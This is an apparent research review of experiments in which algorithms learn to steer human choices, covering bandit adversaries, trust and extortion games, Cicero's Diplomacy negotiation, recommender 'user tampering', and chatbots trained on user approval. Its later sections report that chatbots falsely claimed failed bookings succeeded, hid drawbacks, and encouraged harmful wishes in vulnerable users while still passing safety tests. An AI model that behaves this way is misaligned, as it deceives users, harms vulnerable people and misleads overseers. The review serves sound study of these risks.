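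The designers got the idea while watching lab colleagues try out the static sequences. Because the colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic, the designers guessed that the feeling of understanding a pattern might be attractive in itself. They set the stages by hand and adjusted them after informal tests.

The two submitted versions achieved target shares of 70.4% and 69.2%, or 69.8% combined. The 95% interval for the lead over the top static entry was 3 to 8 percentage points for the first version and 2 to 7 for the second, which puts the top static entry at about 65%. Excluding people who chose the same side more than 95% of the time made no significant difference, so the result doesn't depend on participants who clicked one side without thinking.

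The steering also cost people money, if only a few cents. They were told to collect as many rewards as possible, but those who played against RaCaS earned roughly 25, about what they would have earned by choosing at random. The ones who divided their choices most evenly averaged 28, against 24.6 for everyone else. This makes the result more troubling than the target share alone, because people followed the pattern at the expense of the goal they had been given. Part of the reason is a feedback loop much like the hot stove effect. Someone who seldom tries the other option seldom finds its rewards, so it looks worse than it is, and they try it even less.

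Shani-Narkiss and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake. I would be more cautious, because RaCaS also gives rewards early and hides the other option's rewards, as the trained adversary did. Neither version gave rewards equally often but irregularly, so the competition cannot show how much the regularity contributed. The designers say they cannot separate a liking for predictable outcomes from a sense of control or ordinary reinforcement.

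Their standardised effect size, a Cohen's d of 1.16, also needs careful interpretation. They contrast RaCaS with nudges, for which one meta-analysis found an average d of 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. Cohen's d divides an effect by the spread between people. Averaging each person's score over 100 choices removes much of the noise, which reduces that spread and raises d. If each person had made only one choice and 69.8% had picked the target, d would be about 0.43. That is still far more than 0.04, but the nudges had to influence decisions that people cared about.

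### How much did learning add?

The figures from people in this task are as follows.

| Method | Where the rule came from | Reacts to the person? | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues | Reinforcement learning against a learner model | Yes | 70% |
| RaCaS | Written by hand | Yes | 69.8% |
| Best static entry in the competition | Based on CATIE | No | about 65%, inferred from its gap to RaCaS |
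| Static entry by the designers of RaCaS | Written by hand | No | about 64% |

Ranking the top two rows would be a mistake because different teams ran the experiments on different groups of people, even though the task, budget and pay were the same. Sampling error alone is also much larger than the gap between their results. The effect size for RaCaS implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between participants. If people in the 2020 test varied as much, the average for its 157 participants has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points either way.

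The two figures also reflect different selection methods. RaCaS scored highest among the entries tested on people, and the winner of such a contest has probably had some luck. Two nearly identical versions scored within about a point of each other, which suggests that the luck was small. Dezfouli and colleagues chose their adversary by its performance in simulation, which was better than its performance with people.

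The table allows a rough comparison. A rule that two doctoral students wrote by hand moved people by about 20 points, and so did an adversary trained for hundreds of thousands of iterations on the choices of 484 people. These results show no sign that training found a weakness that a clever designer could not. In their static sequences, the designers of RaCaS had put the target's rewards early and placed the other rewards just after a win, reasoning that people rarely switch when they have just been rewarded. The trained adversary arrived at much the same tactics.

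Reacting to the person seems to raise the target share, perhaps by five percentage points. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the Q-learner's target share also rose, from 64% with the best fixed sequence they found to 70% with the trained network that reacted to the learner's choices. The comparison among people isolates this effect less well, because RaCaS also differed from the static entries in its central idea. A fairer test would give each new participant the exact sequence of rewards that RaCaS had produced for someone else. Any drop in the target share would then occur because the rewards no longer responded to the participant's own choices.

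These results do not set an upper limit. RaCaS's designers regard 69.8% as a lower bound on what their approach can do, because several of their settings were arbitrary. A choice between two squares also leaves little room for invention. Learning might outperform human designers in a task with thousands of possible messages, where no one can think through all the options, but this task cannot test that.

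The stronger and more worrying argument for learning is that it requires less human labour. RaCaS solves one problem, and its designers needed an insight into that problem to design it. The procedure in the 2020 study needed data and a stated goal. With changes to the inputs and the training algorithm, it also produced the go/no-go sequence and the adversaries for the investment game, and nobody had to work out beforehand how people could be led astray in any of the tasks.

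*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) later applied a similar method to tasks closer to office work. In one task, people judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend. An AI system gave them a recommendation and an explanation showing how much each fact, such as age or education, had counted towards it.

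The researchers first trained a small neural network on the decisions of 272 people across four tasks, and it predicted between 65% and 79% of the decisions correctly. They then altered the explanations step by step to increase the network's predicted probability of the decision they wanted. In the income task, for instance, they wanted people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners. The recommendations stayed the same, and each altered explanation still had to support its recommendation.

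This time the experiment had proper comparison groups. New participants were randomly assigned to see either altered explanations or explanations from one of two standard methods, and those who saw the altered ones made significantly less fair decisions. When Li and Yin optimised the explanations for accuracy instead, people's decisions improved in most of the tasks. The method did not use reinforcement learning or adapt to the individual. Its model mispredicted at least a fifth of people's decisions but was still accurate enough to steer them, and they generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations.

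## Repeated games and negotiation with people

People who choose between two squares on a screen see the choice as a task rather than a contest with an opponent. But in a repeated game or a negotiation, they face a counterpart whose success depends partly on their decisions, and they can retaliate if it treats them badly.

### A ten-round trust game

In their third experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues used a game between an investor and a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units and can give any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. People recruited online played the investor and earned one cent per unit. The algorithm played the trustee and chose what share of the tripled sum to return, in steps of 25%.

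Suppose a person has 20 units and invests 10, which are tripled so that the trustee receives 30. If the trustee repays half, the person ends the round with 25 units and the trustee with 15. If it repays a quarter, they end with 17.5 and 22.5, and if it repays nothing, with 10 and 30. The person loses units if the trustee repays less than a third. Someone who invests nothing keeps all 20 units and leaves the trustee with none, so even a selfish trustee has to keep the person willing to invest.

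The game had two adversaries, one selfish and one fair. The selfish adversary's reward in each round was the amount it kept. The fair adversary received no reward until the tenth round, when its reward was minus the difference between the two players' total earnings. In the random-repayment data used for the learner model, people generally invested more after the trustee returned a larger share. (The paper calls this condition a "random investor", but people were the investors, so it must mean a random trustee.) Generous repayments can therefore bring the trustee more money later, but each one leaves it with less now.

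Against 209 people, the selfish adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. It began with high repayments and then cut them sharply. In the last round, when no further investment could follow, it repaid nothing. It also adapted to each person, repaying up to 75% of the proceeds when someone invested only about 20% of their units early on, apparently to encourage larger investments.

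The fair adversary, which played 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two trustees. For an investment I, the repayment share p that makes a single round equal solves

20 − I + 3Ip = 3I(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3 − 10/(3I)

For an investment of 10 units, the repaid fraction p that equalises the two players' totals is one third, and the adversary repaid around 30%. For an investment of 20, p is one half and both players earn 30. Below 5 units, p is negative because the person comes out ahead even if the adversary keeps everything. The adversary therefore had to get people who invested little to invest more before it could equalise the totals. It repaid small investments generously in the early rounds, which temporarily widened the gap, and later repaid in proportion to the investment. People's investments rose over the ten rounds.

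The earnings alone are weak evidence that the selfish adversary influenced anyone. The random trustee repaid half on average, so it kept 1.5 units per unit invested. A trustee that always repaid a quarter would keep 2.25 units, and would earn more than the random one even if people invested almost a third less. The adversary's generous early repayments are better evidence of strategy, since they make sense only as a way to attract later investments. As in the bandit task, though, the researchers did not compare the adversary with a simple hand-written rule, such as repaying half for five rounds and then nothing.

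### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

The selfish adversary took much of its profit late, after building trust. A player can also take more than an equal share throughout the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) paid each player 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 50 cents and the other player nothing.

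In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that one player in the repeated game can force a linear relation between the two players' average earnings, whatever the other player does. For a program playing against a person, the relation is

person's earnings − b = s × (program's earnings − b)

In an extortionate strategy, b is the 10 cents from mutual defection. With s at one third, the program earns three cents above that level for every cent the person earns above it. In a generous strategy, b is the 30 cents from mutual cooperation, and the program's earnings fall three cents below that level for every cent the person's fall below it.

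Hilbe and colleagues programmed a strong version (s = 1/3) and a mild version (s = 2/3) of each strategy. These rules do not learn, so the experiment shows only how people respond to them. The strong versions cooperated with the following probabilities.

| Previous round | Strong extortion | Strong generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69.2% | 100% |
| Only the program cooperated | 0% | 18.2% |
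| Only the person cooperated | 53.8% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36.4% |

The extortionate programs also open by defecting, and the generous ones open by cooperating. If a person always cooperates with the strongly extortionate program, it cooperates in about 64% of rounds, and the person averages 19 cents while the program averages 37. If the person always defects, both get 10 cents. A person who cares only about money would therefore cooperate every time and accept the unequal split.

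Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students each play 60 rounds of a repeated game against either an extortionate or a generous program. The students weren't told how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. They cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but the generous programs earned about 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous ones.

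Extortion earned less because students cooperated less, which also reduced their own earnings. When students facing strong extortion cooperated 10% less often, the program lost 2.9 cents per round and the student lost 1.1 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, partly driven by a wish for fairness, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. A simpler habit of tending to copy the program's previous move would also explain much of the pattern. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected, and an extortionate program defects more often.

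People did give in to extortion in a long game when they knew their opponent was a program. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with the strong strategies and 256 students. The game lasted either 60 or 500 rounds, and half of the students were told that they were playing a fixed computer program. Among students who were not told, generosity earned more in both lengths of game. Among those who were, the two strategies earned about the same in the short game, but in the long one extortion averaged 2.94 points per round and generosity 2.26. In the last 60 rounds extortion averaged 3.13, more than the 3 points each player gets from constant mutual cooperation. Students cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100.

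Disclosure thus made people easier to exploit, at least in a long game. One likely reason is that people demand less fairness from a machine than from another person. Another is that punishing a fixed program cannot change its behaviour. The experiment does not separate these reasons, because the instructions disclosed both that the opponent was a machine and that its program was fixed. The difference matters for learning algorithms, because users might have a reason to punish a machine that adapts to them.

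### Learning influence from recorded play

Offline, or batch, reinforcement learning needs no learner model. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used it to train an agent for a cooperative game from a fixed set of records, without trying anything out on people or in a simulator.

The game was a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen, put onions or tomatoes into a pot, and plate and deliver the soup. The researchers recorded 25 long sessions between pairs of people. In five of them, one player also earned a small reward for putting ingredients on counters, without the other player knowing. The researchers then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it. In another, it counted double if it contained only tomatoes. None of the recordings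 showed anyone deliberately influencing a partner to meet these new goals.

The algorithm could still combine pieces of different recordings. In one, a player picks up a plate by mistake and leaves it on a counter. In another, a player sees a plate nearby, picks it up and delivers a soup. The reward for the delivery raises the estimated value of having a plate near the partner. Q-learning then raises the estimated value of the preceding action, putting the plate there. The method also lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't contain, which limits extrapolation error.

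Ten people played with the resulting agent and with several alternatives, for 30 games with each method in each kitchen. The agent scored higher than programs that copied human play and one trained with simulated partners. In one game, it put a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion to plate the soup.

A second version also estimated the partner's current strategy from their recent actions. In a kitchen where tomato soups counted double, this agent blocked its partner when they headed for the onions and moved aside once they turned to the tomatoes. To check whether the higher scores came from influence, Hong and colleagues replaced the person with a script that always chose onions. The agents then scored about the same, which is good evidence that the better agent's advantage with people came from changing what they did. Their other evidence,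 that teams scored more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, is weaker because teams have to cook a soup before they can deliver one.

The agent used both tactics to raise the team's score. Blocking the onions was mildly coercive because it removed an option, whereas the partner was free to ignore a plate the agent passed. A human teammate could have mentioned the tomato bonus instead, but this agent had no way to speak. The paper also warns that an agent with the wrong objective could use the same means to push people towards worse decisions.

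### Cicero and the question of deception

Meta's program Cicero negotiated with people in natural language while playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Players negotiate in private before each turn and then move at the same time, and their promises aren't binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, entered Cicero in 40 online games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. The researchers didn't explicitly tell people that an AI was playing in these games, and only one player voiced a suspicion, in a chat after a game.

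Cicero first predicts what each player will do from the board and their conversations. Its planning algorithm assumes that player i chooses a policy π_i that maximises

u_i(π) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the player's expected score, and τ_i is a model, trained on human games, of how people usually play in that situation. D_KL measures how far the policy departs from τ_i. A high λ keeps the predictions close to typical human play, while a low λ shifts them toward moves with high expected scores.

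Cicero then picks its own move and, from the moves the recipient might plausibly make, the one that would help Cicero most. A language model writes a message to fit both moves. Before sending the message, Cicero estimates how players would react and discards it if it would lower Cicero's expected score. This check makes the messages a case of strategic influence, since Cicero selects them partly for their predicted effect on other players. However, Cicero considers only the current turn when reasoning about dialogue, and does not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

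Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it spoke to, while the Washington Post called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". Both descriptions could seem reasonable given Cicero's design. Cicero writes each message to match the move it currently intends, but it recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives another message. It can therefore make a promise that matches its plan, then change the plan and break the promise without warning. It also filters out messages that would reveal a damaging plan, such as an attack on the recipient. A person could end up with a false belief even if none of Cicero's messages contradicted its plan at the time.

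*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure this in 24 new games. This time the people knew that a computer was playing, and they marked which messages they thought were lies. Before each round of negotiation, players entered the moves they were planning, so the researchers could count a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted it without having planned it. They counted a commitment as broken if a player promised a move and then didn't make it.

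Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it broke promises less often than people did. The software found a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. People nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the share for messages from other people. They also judged each other's honesty poorly, catching only five of the 45 lies that they admitted telling each other.

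The low rate of broken promises isn't strong evidence of honesty. The detector's precision was 0.51, so about half of the broken commitments it reported were false alarms. It also missed promises about alliances, as opposed to specific moves, and counted honest changes of plan as deception. The results are consistent with Cicero being no more deceptive than its opponents, but they don't show that it was honest.

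Cicero was also less persuasive than people. Its suggestions succeeded with people 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Some of this gap may reflect distrust, because players knew that a bot was present and became fairly good at identifying it. They also lied to it more. By their own account, about 5% of their messages to Cicero were lies, against 2% of their messages to each other. (Wongkamjan and colleagues give 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent.)

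Language seems to have contributed little to Cicero's victories. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 territories that count towards winning, and the interval around that estimate included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 territories. Cicero is therefore better evidence that an algorithm can plan its messages strategically than that such messages influence people. Its language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, so its weak persuasion is little evidence of what current models could do.

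### Merging in front of the same driver

Algorithms can also influence people through movement. A self-driving car that always gives way is safe and easy to predict, but drivers who meet it repeatedly may learn not to let it in. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) studied this problem in a driving simulator. Its controller estimates how likely the driver thinks the car is to yield and plans the car's movements partly to influence that belief. The controller does not learn its policy from experience.

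The planner minimises

β × (influence cost) + (1 − β) × (trust cost)

subject to limits on collision risk and on how poorly the merge itself may go. The influence cost is low when the driver is unsure what the car will do, and the trust cost is low when the driver can predict it. With β at 1 the car tries to remain unpredictable, and with β at 0 it tries to be transparent. An adaptive version switches between the two. It chooses influence when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded or when the driver seems to expect it to yield, and returns to transparency when neither is true.

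Thirty people drove 20 merges with each version. Against the transparent car, they got further along the lane instead of yielding, and did so increasingly as the merges went on. The other two versions held them back by similar amounts. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for trust that the car would behave safely was 5 for the transparent version, 3 for the adaptive one and 2 for pure influence. Median comfort ratings were 5, 4 and 2.

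Switching therefore preserved some trust without a detectable loss of influence, although a rating of 3 is below the middle of the scale and a study of 30 people could miss a modest difference in influence. In simulations, a car that was assertive but predictable had no more influence than the transparent one, which Mun and colleagues take as evidence that the influence comes from unpredictability. But they had programmed their simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when the car was predictable, so that result was partly built into the simulation. The experiment with people did not include an assertive, predictable car, which might have kept its place in traffic without making drivers so uneasy.

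### When people can retaliate, leave or learn

Retaliation restrains an algorithm only if it lowers the algorithm's reward. In the trust game, the selfish adversary earns less reward when people withhold investments, so its training favours keeping them fairly content until near the end. Retaliation would be less of a restraint on an algorithm rewarded for beating its counterpart. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes the same problem among human players. Extortionate players earned less than generous ones in the game itself, because their partners often refused to cooperate. A €10 bonus more than made up for the loss, and the extortionate players did not become more cooperative when punished.

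The option to leave may offer better protection. Wang and colleagues conclude that people facing an extortionate strategy cannot avoid extortion unless they can leave the game. Their students could defect, but mutual defection earned them only 1 point per round. An investor in the trust game loses less by refusing, since they keep all 20 units. This may be one reason the selfish adversary had to begin generously.

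Experiments in which people play each other also suggest that extortion depends on how good the alternatives are. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Otherwise, attempts at extortion only made cooperation break down. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports on games in which one player had more power than the others. In a treatment where players could be replaced, powerful players who used extortion earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. Their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1, yet cooperated no less. A company that people can easily replace is less able to extort them than one they depend on.

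What people learn over repeated games can help either them or the algorithm. Over 500 rounds, students learned to accept an unequal split because resisting it cost them money. Over 20 merges, drivers learned to take advantage of a car that drove politely. People who had already played against Cicero were better at recognising it than newcomers. In all of these experiments, the algorithm's rules were fixed before the test began. It could react to people within those rules but could not revise them when people found a counter-strategy. A commercial system that retrains on its users' responses could revise its rules, and none of these studies shows whether people would still keep up.

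## How ordinary training can produce influence nobody asked for

A commercial system that retrains on its users' responses learns from people it has already affected. Its designers may want only more clicks, time spent or approval. But the system can increase these rewards either by serving users better or by changing users so that they click, stay or approve more.

### Clicks from a changed user

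Suppose a feed shows one item per round and earns a point for each click. Users click on neutral items half the time. They click on a provocative item 40% of the time at first, but 80% of the time once they have seen one. Over ten rounds, neutral items earn 10 × 0.5 = 5 expected clicks, while provocative items earn

0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6

A policy that counts only the next click picks the neutral item, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The user then never sees a provocative item, so the policy makes the same choice in every round. A policy that plans for all ten rounds picks provocative items from the start. It gives up a tenth of a click in the first round and gains three tenths in each of the other nine.

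This takes very little foresight. Over just two rounds, provocative items already earn 1.2 clicks against 1.0. If the rounds continue indefinitely and the reward has a discount factor γ, like LinkedIn's, provocative items win when

0.4 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ) > 0.5/(1 − γ), which gives γ > 0.25

So a click in the next round only has to count for a little more than a quarter of a click now.

The arithmetic would be the same for a listener who is unimpressed by their first jazz record but grows to love jazz. The reward counts only clicks, so it doesn't distinguish a user whose taste has broadened from one who has become easier to provoke.

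*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave the general phenomenon its name. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A feed can cause it by changing people's interests or by changing who uses the feed. For example, if the designers score a feed on how well it predicts clicks, driving away unpredictable users improves the score. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision warning makes collisions rarer.

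### When changing the user pays

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, applied causal influence diagrams to feeds. They are concerned about the path from a recommendation, through the user's unobserved opinions, to later clicks. They call a recommender's use of this path "user tampering". They argue that designers can't simply remove it, because a recommender has to learn from users' responses to do its job.

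Since a policy might never exploit such a path, Kasirzadeh and Evans add a second definition. A policy exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it acts differently from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations never changed anyone's preferences. In the ten-round example, provocative items would then stay at 40%, and training would produce a policy that picks neutral ones. The choice of provocative items therefore depends on their effect on the user's preferences.

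*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a condition under which the best policy is to change the user. The theorem covers a person with two possible sets of preferences and a system with one action that moves the person permanently from the first set to the second. The system scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, as a click counter does. If the best average reward per round after the change exceeds the best without it by any fixed margin, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person. This is because any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain recurs in every later round. In the ten-round example, the average is 0.8 after the change and 0.5 without it.

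The theorem describes optimal policies, which real training may not find, and it excludes people who change back. A longer horizon can also remove an incentive to mislead people. Suppose users click on accurate headlines 50% of the time and on a misleading one 70% of the time, but then lose trust and click on everything only 30% of the time. A policy that maximizes only the next click shows the misleading headline. Over ten rounds, that choice yields an average of 0.7 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.4 clicks instead of 5, so a policy that maximizes total clicks avoids it.

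### Short-sighted algorithms can learn it too

Making a system count only the next click does not always prevent the first kind of influence. The policy in the ten-round example behaved well because it had the correct click rate for new users, who click on provocative items only 40% of the time. Many systems have to estimate such rates from data. Suppose a feed picks items at random for ten rounds and keeps a single average for each type, without recording what the user has already seen. It will show about five provocative items, the first with a 40% chance of a click and the other four with an 80% chance. The average is 72%, so the feed rates provocative items as better, even though its objective is still only the next click.

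Krueger and colleagues found a similar failure in a simple test where an algorithm repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but lost a full point in the next. The researchers set γ to zero, so the algorithm should have ignored the next round and defected. In three of five runs, Q-learning instead kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which earned 0, with defecting after defection, which earned −½.

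A second source of influence is the process that selects the algorithm. Population-based training runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that looked only at the current round almost always passed the researchers' tests when they trained alone. In large populations they often failed, because a learner that happened to cooperate scored well and was more likely to survive. No individual learner planned ahead, but the selection favoured those that behaved as if they did. A company makes a similar selection by hand when it compares two versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with more returning users.

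### Simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on five simulated users, whose politics ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each session, the recommender made 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user initially clicked on left-wing items 40% of the time and on centrist or right-wing items 10% of the time. The researchers programmed each recommendation from the opposing side to make a user more likely to click on items from their own side, up to 75% of the time. They based this on research that found people can become more polarised after seeing opposing views.

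The recommender learned to proceed in stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing items, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing items, although they seldom clicked on these. It then returned to left-wing items and got the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left centrists' views alone, so it adapted its influence to the individual.

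A cruder recommender chose sources at random for ten rounds and then stayed with the one that had received the most clicks. It collected similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a further reason to worry, because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy when a safer one would have collected about as much reward. However, ten random rounds would include about three items from the opposing side, so the cruder recommender also benefited from some accidental polarisation. The comparison therefore can't show how much polarisation added to the rewards.

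Krueger and colleagues built a toy news recommender that was scored on how well it predicted clicks. Users became more interested in topics they saw in the top position, and they came back less often if they disliked the top article. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training improved the predictions, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Among learners with less than 60% accuracy, it caused less change than ordinary training, so the extra influence appeared only in fairly capable systems.

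*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, which let the feed get more engagement from them. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning moved most users to one such set of preferences, and a short-sighted recommender did the same more weakly. The researchers then also judged the items users chose by the preferences the users had started with, and by those they would have developed under random recommendations.

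| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender with the most engaged users was therefore giving them items that their former selves would have found worthless.

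All three simulations assume that recommendations change people in ways that improve the algorithm's score. Krueger and colleagues say so explicitly, and the 2022 study uses a setting chosen so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary training finds and uses such an effect where one exists, but they can't show how strong the effect is in people.

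### What the remedies cost

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates several learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that changes its users leaves the benefit to the next learner. This nearly eliminated the problem in most of their tests, although with ten learners and very frequent selection, learners still sacrificed the present for the future in as many as 20% of moves. It did not work in the news recommender. It also requires several groups of users that don't affect one another's behaviour, which may not exist on a social network.

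Designers could also reward a recommender for the clicks that a fixed model of the user predicts, rather than the clicks the user actually makes. Changing the user would then not increase its reward. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests. They conclude that there is no quick fix. They suggest, but do not test, that reinforcement learning could represent the interests of content creators or society while a simpler method handles the user's engagement.

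The penalty in the table comes from the 2022 study. It adds the two alternative valuations to the reward with equal weight, so the penalised recommender scores high on them partly because it was trained to. Its engagement was 30% lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, and also lower than the short-sighted recommender's. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company whose revenue depends on engagement would probably disagree. The penalty also discourages harmless changes, since it applies to any departure from the two reference points.

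To apply the penalty, a company would need a model that predicts how users' preferences will change. The researchers trained one on 7,500 simulated sessions and used it both to train recommenders and to evaluate them. It ranked the policies correctly but overestimated the score of the one that changed users most, giving 7.17 for the sum of the three measures when the true value was 3.36. For the penalised policy, its estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The overestimate resembles the extrapolation error of the bandit adversary's learner model. It is a weakness in a safety check because the error was largest for the policy that most needed a warning.

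The 2024 paper compared eight objectives in search of one that would need no such patch. Each either permitted influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be of much use. Scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment creates the incentive to change those preferences. Scoring every moment by the person's final preferences is even more permissive, because the system can ignore what the person wanted before it changed their preferences.

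Serving a person's initial preferences can also harm them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. The strictest of the eight objectives allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have, and in some of the paper's examples only doing nothing meets that standard.

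Carroll and colleagues also show that two situations can have the same mathematical structure even though the influence seems sinister in one and desirable in the other. If that is right, no formula can decide from the rewards and probabilities alone which influence is legitimate, and somebody has to make a moral judgement about each case.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Language models usually learn from people's ratings of their replies. Raters score a reply after reading it, so it can earn a high score by being good or by misleading them. When users give the feedback, the conversation may reveal what kind of person is judging, which is information the model seldom has about paid raters.

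*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on user feedback. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and other language models played its users and gave the feedback. Each round of training made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely, and the updated model then generated new conversations for the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

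In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to react badly to errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them went ahead. The researchers concede that this second setting was unrealistic, because the simulated users always enjoyed the result and gave higher ratings afterwards.

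The most troubling experiment used therapy-like conversations. The researchers divided the simulated users into a large group that rewarded sound advice and a small one that rewarded encouragement of harmful wishes, such as a desire to use drugs. Background notes described members of the small group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when the small group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise its members and encourage their harmful wishes, while still advising everyone else appropriately. The result didn't depend on those particular descriptions. Any cue that separated the groups would presumably have the same effect, because the reward is highest when the model treats them differently.

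This makes the behaviour hard to detect. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Those tests contained nothing like the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

The attempted remedies also worked poorly. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training material, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, though, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success but not from steering people away from booking, which the filter was less likely to detect.

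The training horizon was only one or two turns. When the researchers tried longer horizons, up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The chatbot therefore mostly learned to exploit tendencies that users already had, which requires less planning than changing their preferences.

The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice, so we can't infer from the experiment how many real people would, though with a threshold as low as 2%, few would be needed. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues with human evaluators, in which training on ratings made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

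### Drafts that win an audience

A company can also train a model on an audience's preferences, without any conversation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two drafts for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the draft most of them preferred. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another language model checked the resulting texts for false or misleading claims.

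| Task and model | Gain over an even split with the untrained model (percentage points) | Messages with false or misleading claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

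The falsehoods were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The models had explicit instructions to remain truthful.

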